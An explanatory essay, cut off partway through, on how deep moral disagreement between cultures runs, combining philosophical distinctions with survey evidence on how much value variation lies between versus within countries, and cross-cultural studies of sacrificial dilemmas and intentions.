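# How deep is moral disagreement between cultures?

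## What makes a moral disagreement deep or shallow?

Few philosophers, anthropologists or psychologists doubt that societies judge differently about marriage, punishment, the killing of animals or what children owe their parents. They disagree about what these differences show. One view takes them as a sign that cultures have different basic values. The other holds that people everywhere care about much the same things, that most variation is between people within the same culture, and that the remaining differences between cultures are small or can be separated from what they share. Anyone who wants to combine many people's values into one decision, by a vote, a treaty or some other rule, needs to know which view is closer to the truth.

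Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC, gives an example about funerals (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920). King Darius of Persia asks some Greeks at his court what price would make them eat their fathers' dead bodies, and they answer that no price would. While the Greeks listen through interpreters, he then asks some Callatiae, an Indian people who eat their dead parents, what would make them willing to burn their fathers. The Callatiae cry out that he should not speak of so horrid an act. Herodotus ends by quoting the poet Pindar's line that "custom is lord of all".

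The two peoples disagree sharply about cremation, but they may differ in their values or only in how they honour the dead. To tell which, we would need to know why the Callatiae ate their dead, and Herodotus does not report this. Rachels (1999), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, offers a guess that eating the flesh might express a wish for the dead person's spirit to live on within the family, in which case burning the corpse would look like scorn. If so, both peoples would want to honour a dead father and would differ only about what honours him.

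Better evidence comes from the South Fore of Papua New Guinea, who did eat their dead relatives. *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2008) describes their reasoning. Worms would eat the body if the family buried it, and maggots would eat it if they laid it on a platform. The Fore thought it much better for people who had loved the deceased to eat it. They also believed that each person had several souls, and that the rite kept the dead person's abilities in the family and held the dangerous pollution of the decaying flesh inside the women who ate it, until a later ceremony drew the pollution out. Early anthropologists had attributed the practice mainly to gastronomy. Their explanation suggests a stark difference in values, whereas the later account describes love, grief and an unfamiliar theory of the soul. The Fore's reasons do not prove anything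 about the Callatiae in India in the time of Darius.

### Values and verdicts

A value, such as loyalty or freedom, is a lasting aim or standard that a person uses to rank actions and outcomes. A moral judgment is a verdict on a particular act or practice, such as that it is wrong to burn one's dead father. Moral judgments depend on both values and factual beliefs, so two people who share every relevant value can still reach opposite verdicts.

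Psychologists can observe part of this gap. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which a given value mattered and what people did in them. Across 23 values, they found several meaningful differences between countries in the behaviours people described, and a great deal of variation within each country. In a second study, with 677 participants, people could match behaviours to the right values even when only people from other countries had suggested them. For example, a British student might not think of a Brazilian example of loyalty but could still recognise it as loyalty. The samples were educated and mostly upper-middle-class, which may have made the three countries look more alike than they are.

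Some disagreements are harder to classify as deep or shallow. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less strongly. The two attitudes had a slight negative association in Turkey and a positive one in most other European countries. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether Turks and other Europeans apply the same value to different things, or whether equality that leaves out the sexes is a different value under the same name.

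### Three questions in one word

People who call a disagreement "deep" may mean any of three separate things: that it is fundamental, that it accounts for much of the variation between people, or that nobody can settle it in isolation.

A fundamental disagreement is one that would remain if the parties agreed on the facts, reasoned well and were impartial. A derived disagreement arises when people who share values hold different factual beliefs, live in different circumstances or make errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) makes nearly the same distinction and calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the most favourable conditions human inquirers could hope for. Its example of a derived disagreement is polygamy, which two societies with the same basic principles may view differently because they live in different conditions.

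The definition is hard to apply because philosophers don't agree on what counts as an error. Suppose a dispute persists only because of strong emotion. The dispute is derived if emotion distorts moral judgment, but it may be fundamental if emotion is one of the ways people notice what matters. According to the encyclopedia, confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical may be premature until philosophers have settled such questions.

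It can also be unclear whether a disagreement is about facts or values, as with abortion. In the Center for Humans and Nature's *Why We Disagree on Matters of Conscience*, the anthropologist Les Beldo imagines two people who both hold human life sacred but disagree about when a fetus becomes a person. He calls this mostly a dispute about classification. David Wong, a philosopher who defends a form of relativism, writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral relativism* (1998) that relativists take the opposite view. They count the moral status of the fetus among the disagreements that differences in non-moral belief cannot explain. Which view is right depends largely on what "person" means. Beldo's is right if the word is a description, like "mammal". But if calling something a person already means that killing it is a grave wrong, then disagreeing about whether a fetus is a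 person is a moral disagreement.

Beldo's other example avoids this difficulty. A whaler from a Native American tribe in the Pacific Northwest and an anti-whaling activist agree that gray whales are intelligent and sensitive, feel pain and form relationships, but only the whaler thinks it is right to hunt them. Beldo allows that different beliefs about death might still explain the dispute, but he thinks it may reflect a real difference of principle.

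The size of a moral difference between cultures is distinct from its depth. One measure of size is the between-culture share, the fraction of all variation in a value score that is due to differences between cultures' averages. A researcher can calculate it from a survey without knowing why people answered as they did.

The depth of a moral disagreement also depends on whether it is separable, meaning that it touches only some parts of what people value, so that they can settle it apart from the rest. In the simplest case, a person's overall ranking of possible worlds is a sum, *f*(funerals) + *g*(everything else). If Greeks and Callatiae have different *f* but the same *g*, they can settle the funeral question by any means they like without reopening anything in *g*. The ranking is no longer a sum of this kind when one part changes what a person wants from another. Funerals can be less separable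 than they look. A different rule about corpses would have changed a good deal else in Fore life, given what Whitfield and colleagues report about the Fore rite. It tested loyalties, since the Fore believed that the pollution would attack any woman who ate if her family had a hand in the death. It obliged the family to make payments of food to the women who had eaten. It also spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that killed mostly women and children.

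A moral disagreement can be fundamental but rare. Utilitarians judge an act by the total welfare it produces, while Kantians hold that some duties bind whatever the total, so they may disagree about sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred. Some theorists treat this dispute as a likely case of fundamental disagreement because the two camps often work in the same departments and know each other's arguments well. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to say, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time. Committed utilitarians and Kantians are a tiny part of any population, and if every country had them in the same proportions, their dispute would contribute nothing to the between-culture share.

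Cultures can also reach different verdicts while sharing the value behind them. Rachels imagines a poor society that will not eat its cows, even when food is short, because its members believe that human souls pass into animals and that a cow may be somebody's grandmother. This society and one that eats beef would agree that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, but disagree about whether a cow could be her. If we compared the two, the between-culture share of the variation would be close to 100% for verdicts on eating beef and close to zero for the underlying value.

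### Splitting the variation

A small example shows all the arithmetic behind such percentages. In it, two countries have three people each, and each person scores the importance of some value.

| Country | Scores | Average | Squared distances from the country's average | Squared distances from the overall average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 |
| B | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 |

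The last column adds up to 22, the total sum of squares, which measures how much all six people vary around the overall average. The column before it adds up to 16, which measures how much they vary around their own country's average. The difference, 6, is the variation between countries. A direct calculation also gives 6, because each country's average is 1 point from the overall average, so each of the six people adds 1 squared, or 1. The between-country share is therefore 6/22, or 27%.

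In this example, 73% of the variation lies within the countries, yet the countries plainly differ. If we pair each person in A with each person in B, the person from B scores higher in six of the nine pairs, the person from A scores higher in one, and two pairs tie.

The share also depends on how much scores vary within each country, as well as on the gap between the averages. If the gap stays at 2 points but the scores spread out to 0, 4, 8 in one country and 2, 6, 10 in the other, the share falls to 9%. If everyone in A answers 4 and everyone in B answers 6, it rises to 100%. For two groups of equal size and equal spread, the share equals *d*²/(*d*² + 4), where *d* is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. A gap of two thirds of a standard deviation therefore gives a share of only 10%.

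### Combining values, together or apart

An aggregation procedure, such as majority voting or averaging scores, is a rule that turns many people's values or preferences into a decision or a ranking. Some proposals, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition for a powerful AI, would idealise people's wishes before combining them.

A procedure has divergent outputs when it yields different decisions for different groups. This can happen in two ways. The procedure may be run once for everybody and produce a decision that treats groups differently, as when the Greeks and Callatiae vote together and decide that each people may dispose of its own dead as it sees fit. Or it may be run separately for each group, as when the Greeks and Callatiae hold separate votes and reach different results.

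If each people votes alone and demands its own rite for the whole empire, the separate runs produce two orders that can't both be carried out. A joint vote of the same people might favor tolerance, or a single compromise that neither group would have picked. Similarly, suppose the six scores in the table rate a proposed law, which passes if its average exceeds 5. Separate runs reject it in country A, where the average is 4, and pass it in country B, where the average is 6. The joint run gives an average of exactly 5, so it rejects the law for everyone.

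Just before the story of Darius, Herodotus writes that if every nation were invited to pick the best customs in the world, each would, "after examination", choose its own. This does not imply that their disagreement is fundamental, because they may still hold different beliefs about the facts behind those customs. A people can examine every funeral custom on earth without changing its mind about what happens to the soul, and Herodotus does not suppose that the nations first agree on that.

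Herodotus does seem to have thought the variety of customs legitimate. *Tolerance or Relativism?*, a scholarly appendix on the *Histories*, points out that Darius followed neither of the customs he asked about, and that Herodotus, though Greek, never takes the Greek side. Elsewhere in the *Histories*, the Persian king Cambyses has the corpse of the pharaoh Amasis burned, which a Greek might have mistaken for an ordinary cremation. Herodotus treats it as an outrage because it broke both Persian and Egyptian custom.

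### The two views

The deep view is that cultures differ in their basic values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives its standard formulation as descriptive moral relativism: societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and their disagreements are much more significant than whatever they agree on. This is a claim about what people believe, and it leaves open whether any of them are right. In the twentieth century, its main support came from anthropology, especially from Franz Boas and his students Ruth Benedict, Melville Herskovits and Margaret Mead.

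Defenders of the deep view point to differences in what morality is centred on, rather than to a list of strange customs. In many traditional societies, as Wong describes them in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, morality centres on sustaining a common life of relationships. Much modern Western moral philosophy starts from the rights of individuals, or from total welfare. A difference at that level affects marriage, work, speech and punishment, so nobody can deal with it in isolation. Defenders can grant that every society forbids killing the innocent. They answer, with the political theorist Michael Walzer, that such norms look universal only when stated in very general terms, and that societies disagree about who counts as innocent. They accept that religious belief and hard circumstances explain some disagreements, but deny that they explain disagreements about eating animals or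 sacrificing one person to save many. They can also question agreement in surveys, because two nations may give "equality" the same score and mean different things by it. They could read the Turkish figures this way.

People who think moral disagreement between cultures is shallow point to evidence that values vary mostly within societies. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values (2012)* reports findings from 82 countries that individuals' priorities differ substantially, while the average priorities of most societal groups follow a similar order. Hanel and colleagues cite an estimate that country of origin explains on average only 2–12% of the variation between individuals. Those who hold the shallow view take seriously the parallel with human genetic variation, most of which is also found within populations.

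Rachels argues that all lasting societies must share some values, because no society could survive without them. A group that did not care for its infants would die out. Without a presumption that people tell the truth, there would be no point in asking anyone anything, and without a rule against murder, no one could live safely among others. On this view, most of the remaining disagreement comes from different beliefs and circumstances, or concerns local questions that people can settle one at a time without changing the shared values.

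Holders of this view add that cultures were never uniform. Rachels tells the story of Fauziya Kassindja, who fled Togo as a teenager to escape excision, the cutting of a girl's genitals. Her father had opposed the custom and kept his four older daughters from it. After he died, her paternal grandfather took charge of her and prepared to have her cut, but her mother and eldest sister helped her get away.

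## How much of the variation in values lies between countries?

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) concluded that countries agree about value priorities more than they disagree. They used data from almost 170,000 people in many countries who were asked what they consider important, and split the variation in the answers as in the small example of countries A and B. Many people nevertheless believe that foreigners' values are very different from their own. In a Canadian survey cited by Hanel and colleagues, three quarters of Ontarians felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from theirs.

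### The main estimate

Fischer and Schwartz used data from three sources, each with its own measure of values. A pattern that appears in all three is unlikely to come from the wording of one questionnaire.

| Data set | Countries | Respondents | Who answered | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 67 | 41,968 | Students and teachers | Rated the importance of named values |
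| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 19, all European | 42,359 | Representative samples | Compared themselves with people in short descriptions |
| World Values Survey | 62 | 84,887 | Representative samples | Answered questions about norms, attitudes and preferences |

Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist behind the first two questionnaires, sorts values into ten types. Benevolence is care for the people one is close to, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. Self-direction covers independent thought and choice, and conformity covers obedience and self-discipline. The other six are security, tradition, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and power. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people see the name of a value with a short explanation and rate it as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In the Portrait Values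 Questionnaire, which doesn't name the values, people read about someone who wants to be rich, for instance, and say how much that person is like them.

Country of origin explains on average 2–12% of the variation in values between individuals, according to an estimate that Hanel and colleagues took from Fischer and Schwartz. Suppose two countries are the same size and scores in each follow a bell curve with the same spread. A random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other 58% of the time if country explains 2% of the variation, and 70% of the time if it explains 12%. If the countries had the same average score, the figure would be 50%.

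Some pairs of countries differ much more than that. If 10% of the variation lies between countries, someone from a country two standard deviations above the average of all countries will outscore someone from a country two below it 83% of the time. An average over many values can also hide single topics, such as sexuality, on which countries are much further apart.

Fischer and Schwartz also measured how closely people within a country agree, which the between-country share does not measure. One common index of agreement compares the variance of people's answers with that of random answers, which is 6.67 on a nine-point scale. If a country's answers have a variance of 2, the index is 1 − 2/6.67, or 0.70, where 1 would mean that everybody gave the same answer. The index can be high in every country even when countries do not differ, as when people everywhere give similar answers about honesty.

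This matters because many psychologists define culture as a system of meanings that its members share. By that definition, people within a country should agree on a cultural value, and countries should differ on it. In Fischer and Schwartz's data, only conformity values seemed to fit. Values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence (choosing for oneself, being close to others and being good at things) scored high everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, a survey of therapists in 12 European countries, found a similar pattern and concludes that people differ in values wherever they come from. It describes agreement within countries as very low, which overstates the disagreement about autonomy and relatedness but is closer to the truth for values such as pleasure.

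Fischer and Schwartz say that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values. The results do refute the claim that we can tell a person's values from their nationality. But they are consistent with a weaker claim, that living in a country shifts most people's values a little in the same direction. Their estimate of the variation between countries may also be somewhat low for the world as a whole, because students and teachers everywhere have spent years in school and European countries resemble each other in many ways. The World Values Survey data are less open to either objection.

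### The order of importance

A small between-country share does not show which values people put first. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, averaged the ratings in each nation and ranked the ten value types. They relied mainly on representative or nearly representative samples of adults from a country or region in 13 nations, ranging from 170 people in Jerusalem to more than 3,000 in Finland. Benevolence ranked first, and universalism and self-direction tied for second. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power followed, in that order.

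They compared this order with the answers of about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was .98 for the teachers and .96 for the students. The teachers' and students' orders stayed the same when they gave eight world regions equal weight to keep heavily sampled regions from dominating the result. Of all the samples, 83% had a correlation of at least .80 with the common order.

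A correlation of .80 leaves room for serious disagreement. Suppose a nation swapped benevolence, which is first in the common order, with conformity, which is fifth, and left the other eight value types alone. Its rank correlation with the common order would still be about .81. People there would on average put obedience above caring for friends and family, which could determine how they judged a daughter who refused an arranged marriage. Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that groups vary substantially around the common order. They explain that order by what a society needs to function, much as Rachels explains shared moral rules.

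The choice of values may also favour agreement. The survey has 56 or 57 items, but Schwartz and Bardi used only the 45 whose meanings earlier analyses had found to be nearly equivalent across cultures. This is sensible because it avoids comparing ratings of different things, but it removes the values that cultures understand differently, and cultures may also disagree most about how important those are. Still, the survey does not seem to have missed whole areas of value. Researchers in 18 countries each added as many as six values that mattered in their own culture, and all of the additions fitted into the existing ten types.

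### Nations, ethnic groups and religions

A country may contain several cultures. In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (2015), the economists Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg looked for differences between ethnic groups within 76 countries. They used 808 questions about norms, values and attitudes from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, covering 1981 to 2008. One question was whether a person looking for work would put a good income, a safe job, pleasant colleagues or important work first.

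For each country, the economists defined ethnic groups by either language or the survey's racial categories, whichever came closer to the classifications that other researchers already used. In Zambia, the racial categories put more than 99% of respondents in one group, but respondents spoke 18 languages, so the economists used language. In Venezuela, everyone reported speaking Spanish, so they used the racial categories.

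In the average country, ethnicity helped to predict the answers to 43% of the questions, even after the economists allowed for age, sex, education and income. If ethnicity were unrelated to people's answers, about 5% of questions would have passed this test by chance. The share that passed was 67% in South Asia and 17% in Latin America. But only 1–2% of the variation in answers was between ethnic groups.

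These findings are compatible because a statistical test can detect a very small difference in a large sample. If a country has two ethnic groups of equal size, a between-group share of 1% means that their averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. With 1,500 respondents, roughly the average in these data, a test would almost always detect that gap.

When Desmet and colleagues grouped people by country instead, the between-group share was about five times larger, at around 5–10%, which is in line with Fischer and Schwartz. This also shows that the questions can detect differences between groups where they exist. Adding ethnicity to nationality would not raise the total much. If 7.5% of the variation lies between countries and 1.5% of the rest lies between ethnic groups, the two together account for about 9%.

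Religious differences are harder to classify as variation between or within countries, because one religion can span dozens of countries and one country can contain several religions. Desmet and colleagues sorted people by language or ethnicity, not religion. But they suggest that ethnicity predicts so little about values in Latin America because people of different races there mostly share a language and a religion. If so, some of the difference in values between ethnic groups elsewhere may be due to religion.

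Even differences that account for only 1–2% of the variation can matter politically. Desmet and colleagues found that civil war was more likely in countries where ethnic groups' answers differed more from each other. Ethnic diversity and the overall diversity of people's answers were each only weakly linked to civil war. War may itself drive groups' opinions apart, so the cause could run in either direction.

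*On “Nationology”*, by Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, objects to judging nations by such percentages at all. It argues that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging removes random noise and arbitrary individual variation to leave a nation's central tendency. National averages can indeed be very reliable. If 10% of the variation lies between countries and we draw two separate samples of 1,000 people from each country, the two sets of averages will correlate at about .99. But a national average can be this stable and still predict little about any one citizen.

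However, much of what averaging removes is real disagreement rather than noise, as when 60% of a nation puts freedom above obedience and 40% does the reverse. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, treat the comparison of societies and the study of individual minds as separate traditions with different aims. A procedure for combining everyone's values has to deal with individuals, including those far from their nation's average.

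### Correcting for measurement error

Some of the variation within countries is noise, because people misread questions, answer in a hurry or give a value a 5 on a day when they might have given it a 6. These errors add to the variation within countries but mostly cancel out in national averages, so the observed share of variation between countries is too low.

Suppose 10% of all variation lies between countries and 40% is error of this kind. Removing the error would leave 60% of the original variation, and the between-country share would rise to 0.10/0.60, or about 17%. In general, an observed share *B* becomes *B*/(1 − *E*), where *E* is the fraction of all variation that is error.

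| Observed share | True share if error is 20% | If error is 40% | If error is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 17% | 25% |
| 12% | 15% | 20% | 30% |

An error of 40% is plausible for a single question. The error averaged about 35% in experiments with 67 questions in the European Social Survey, and scores that combine several questions should contain less error.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* gives another rough estimate, from a survey that repeatedly questioned the same people, 10,860 in all, over 11 years. Depending on the value, between 41% and 55% of the variation was between the same person's answers at different times. Some of this must be genuine change. But if all of it were error, and people in other countries were as inconsistent as the Dutch, correcting for it would raise an observed between-country share of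 10% to between 16% and 20%.

The correction is substantial but does not overturn the main finding. If the observed between-country share is 10%, error would have to make up 80% of all variation for the true split between and within countries to be even.

Other errors make countries look more different than they are. A bad translation shifts a whole country's answers, and so does a sample from one unusual city. If 3 of the 10 percentage points in the example came from such errors, the corrected share would be 7/57, or 12%.

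### Do the answers mean the same thing?

People may rate themselves by comparison with those around them. A woman who grew up where children rarely contradict their parents may rate herself as only moderately obedient, because her neighbours are just as obedient. A woman with the same habits in a more permissive country might rate herself as very obedient. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect, and it would hide real differences between countries.

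Response styles can also distort comparisons. People in one country may use the top of the scale for everything, while people in another avoid extreme answers. Fischer and Schwartz report ruling out both response styles and reference-group effects as explanations for their results.

Researchers usually correct for response style by subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. If one person rates three values 7, 6 and 5 and another rates them 5, 4 and 3, both end up with 1, 0 and −1. Schwartz and Bardi made a similar adjustment to the averages of whole samples. The correction suits questions about priorities, since a choice between freedom and obedience depends on which matters more. But if people in one country really do care more about every value, the correction erases that difference too.

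People might also rate values as important without acting on them. Schwartz and Bardi reply that ratings from the same questionnaires correlate as expected with behavior, including how people vote, what they study and whether they cooperate. The evidence comes from 19 countries and territories, including Brazil and China. In Finland and Israel, people keen to make a good impression were no more likely than others to call values important.

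A harder problem is that national averages are comparable only if people who care equally about a value give the same answer wherever they live. The European Social Survey's value questions, asked in 20 countries in 2002–3, met this condition only within some sets of countries. Across all 20, they met a weaker condition, that answers be related to the underlying values in a similar way. We can't tell from this whether the between-country share is too high or too low.

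National averages also leave out how values go together. Rudnev (2018), in *Relations between values vary with economic development*, summarises his research with Vladimir Magun and Schwartz on about a hundred countries and half a million people. In Slovakia, people who value openness to change, which includes self-direction and stimulation, also tend strongly to value self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement. In France the correlation is negative. If the two countries had the same average on every value, the between-country share of the variation would be zero, but the values would still combine differently in each country's citizens. For example, if a policy offered more freedom and more chances to get rich, the two offers would appeal to many of the same people in Slovakia but would tend to appeal to different people in France.

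Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke similarly argue that national averages are too inaccurate to show which values are compatible among the individuals in a culture. They propose using the whole distribution of individuals' values instead.

### Examples of a value

The names of values are so general that it is easy to agree about them, and nearly everyone is in favour of honesty. But when Hanel and colleagues asked Brazilians, Indians and Britons for examples of values, people agreed little even within one country. About 35 people in each country answered for each value. Only seven examples in Brazil, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India were mentioned by at least half of the people asked about a given value.

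Only two differences between countries were very large. When asked about protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indians. When asked about creativity, 57% of British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of Indians. The Indian answers were hard to interpret, perhaps because the students were writing in English, so the researchers left India out of their second study.

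That study used 138 examples, and participants had to pick the matching value from a list of six. The researchers counted a match only if the right value was clearly ahead of the next most popular answer. The Brazilians matched 94 examples correctly and the British 110. Both groups matched 86 of the 137 examples they had in common. The multiple-choice format made matching easier than it is in real life, since someone who would never think of saving water as a way to protect the environment can still choose the environment from a list that also includes loyalty and wealth.

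Brazilian and British participants disagreed widely about five examples. "Living your own life and not following the crowd" meant self-discipline to 84% of the Brazilians and freedom to 83% of the British. Most Brazilians connected customer service with social justice, while most British participants connected it with helpfulness. If a Brazilian and a Briton both rated freedom as a 6, but only the Briton was thinking of people who ignore the crowd, their survey answers would match even though they might disagree about an actual nonconformist.

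Hanel and colleagues think such differences help explain why people overestimate the distance between cultures. We tend to infer other groups' values from their behaviour. An Ontarian who sees an immigrant family behave in an unfamiliar way may not recognise it as loyalty or respect. This supports the shallow view if people would accept the behaviour once they understood it. Being able to match an example to a value does not show that they would, because a person can see that a custom expresses respect for parents and still think it places too great a burden on children.

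### Culture as pressure on individuals

Schwartz later concluded that the low agreement within countries was a reason to rethink what culture is. In *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings* (2014), he describes culture as the system of values that underlies and justifies a society's institutions. On this account, culture is outside individuals, who encounter it as pressure from schools, laws, employers and everyday expectations but need not share its values. For example, a school that ranks its pupils pressures them all to compete, but some will come to love winning and others will hate competing.

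If Schwartz is right, disagreement among citizens doesn't show that their culture is weak, just as speeding doesn't show that a road has no speed limit. He still thinks average personal values can measure culture indirectly, because a common pressure moves people in the same direction, while their individual differences cancel out in the average.

There is some evidence that a country's average matters in this way. *What Kinds of Value Motives* cites research in which a country's average value ratings predicted the moral attitudes of people living there. It also points out that ratings of personal importance mix two motives. Someone may rate obedience highly because they care about it or because they know their society expects them to. If these social expectations vary more between countries than private convictions do, people's own values are even more alike across countries than the surveys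 suggest.

Schwartz's reply supports the idea that cultures differ deeply, but only as a claim about institutions, not individuals. It does not support the view that individual Turks and Swedes mostly have different basic values. A procedure that starts from individuals' values would reveal much the same range of them in each country, in somewhat different proportions. One that starts from institutions, such as a treaty negotiation between governments, would reveal much sharper differences. A country's law usually either permits polygamy or forbids it, so nearly all the variation in such laws lies between countries, however evenly opinion is divided within them.

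## Which moral questions divide cultures most?

Countries differ much more over sex and religion than over most of the values in Schwartz's questionnaires. Differences between countries account for an average of 2–12% of the variation in answers to those questionnaires, but this average obscures larger differences on particular topics. Even among Schwartz's own items, the figure for being devout was about 25%.

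In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025), Palikot, Haas and Kryś calculated the share for each of 243 questions from the seventh round of the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Twenty judges sorted questions by topic, and the researchers averaged the shares within each topic.

| Topic | Average between-country share | Chance that a person from the higher-scoring of two countries outscores a person from the other |
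|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 83% |
| Religion | 26% | 80% |
| Migration | 17% | 74% |
| Corruption | 17% | 74% |
| The economy | 13% | 71% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 67% |

The last column assumes, as before, two countries of equal size whose scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

When the researchers used the survey's own headings instead, the share was below 10% for economic values, science and technology, membership of organisations, and the qualities people want children to have, and 11% for trust. No question had a share above 50%, so even on the most divisive questions, answers varied more within countries than between them. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers compared towns, regions or seven broad cultural zones instead of countries. It changed more when they added more European countries, so the exact figures depend on which countries take part.

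Earlier surveys found the largest differences on similar topics. Palikot and colleagues cite estimates for religiosity that range from about 25% to about 40%. Saucier and colleagues (2014) questioned more than 8,000 people, mostly students, in about 30 countries and found the largest differences in religiosity, ethnocentrism, and family roles and living arrangements. Differences in "moral foundations" (concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) were only moderate.

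Questions about family can be among the most or the least divisive between cultures, depending on what they ask. People almost everywhere say that family is important to them, so very little of the variation in answers to that question is between countries. But two people who both put family first can disagree about whether a grown daughter may live alone.

Many of the most divisive questions are about moral judgments or beliefs about what exists, rather than values in the strict sense. For example, the survey asks whether homosexuality, abortion or divorce can be justified, and whether people believe in God and in hell. Questions about which qualities children should have are closer to questions about values, and countries differ much less on them. This fits the shallow view, on which people apply similar values to different beliefs. But we would see the same pattern if countries differed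 a great deal on a few values that Schwartz's questionnaires cover only briefly, such as sexual purity.

Palikot and colleagues offer some explanations for the pattern, which they came up with after seeing the results. One is that evolution leaves some matters more open than others. Every society has to care for its children, as Rachels argues, but it can raise them under many arrangements of marriage and authority. Another is that societies have had longer to diverge over old institutions like religion than over recent ones like science. This second explanation doesn't account for why countries largely agree about the qualities people want in children, since child-rearing is as old as anything on the list.

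Asking people to judge particular cases can tell us more about why cultures disagree. Something that matters morally in one culture, such as ritual purity, may not matter in another. Two cultures may also recognise the same considerations but give them different weights, or apply them by different rules, such as whether taking someone's property by accident is excusable.

### Sacrificing one person to save others

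For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues asked 27,502 people in 45 countries about versions of a dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In one version, you can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill fewer people. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Earlier research, mostly in Western countries, had found that people are less willing to accept pushing the man than pulling the lever.

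Pushing the man differs from pulling the lever in two ways. It takes personal force, meaning the agent's own physical effort. It also makes his death intended, in the sense that his body is used to stop the trolley, whereas a death on the side track is a side effect. The researchers varied force and intention separately, for example by having a switch drop the man from the bridge. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable) and also judged a matching story about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea.

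| Group of countries | Drop in rating due to force, trolley | Drop due to force, speedboat | Extra drop when force and intention combine, trolley | The same, including people who knew such dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 1.18 | none | 0.85 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.23 | 1.17 |

Personal force and intention both made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three groups of countries. The effects of force were small to moderate (0.27 to 0.59 standard deviations) and were no larger in the West, where psychologists first found them.

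Only the way force and intention reinforced each other seemed to vary by culture. Western participants objected to force much more when the death was also intended. The fourth column suggests that Eastern participants did not, but this is weak evidence of a cultural difference. The researchers had planned for 1,800 people per group in this test but ended up with 323 in the East and 690 in the South after excluding 80.6% of the full sample, most often because people already knew such dilemmas. When they excluded nobody, there was strong evidence in the East too that force and intention reinforced each other in the trolley story.

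But in the speedboat story, the combined effect was never clear outside the West. That story was written for Americans, and Eastern participants were about twice as likely as Western ones to say they found the dilemmas confusing. The researchers also expected the combined effect to be stronger in collectivist countries, where people put the group before the individual, but found no strong evidence of this.

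People in all three groups therefore responded to the same considerations, and perhaps gave them similar weights. Their overall ratings may still have differed. If force lowers ratings by one point in two countries, ratings may fall from 7 to 6 in one and from 4 to 3 in the other, and the two countries would disagree about most such cases. Bago and colleagues' participants were also mostly young, educated and online. The willingness to sacrifice one person to save several is not confined to people like them, though. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua readily accept it too.

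Differences of weight are easier to see in *The Moral Machine experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018). People in 233 countries and territories used a website to make about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. On the whole, they preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's.

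The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of Eastern countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. A Southern group, which included much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Both groups still leaned the same way as everyone else, so they differed in how much age or species counted. The figures may exaggerate how much either counts for anyone, because visitors had to pick one group to die and could not answer that it should make no difference. The visitors were also volunteers, many of them young men, and may not have been typical of their countries.

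### Accidents and intentions

Most people in Western countries think hurting someone by accident is much less bad than doing it on purpose. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people elsewhere agree by interviewing 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

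Participants heard about a man who took someone's bag, poisoned a well, hit someone or ate forbidden food. In some versions he acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. They rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether he should be punished and what others would think of him.

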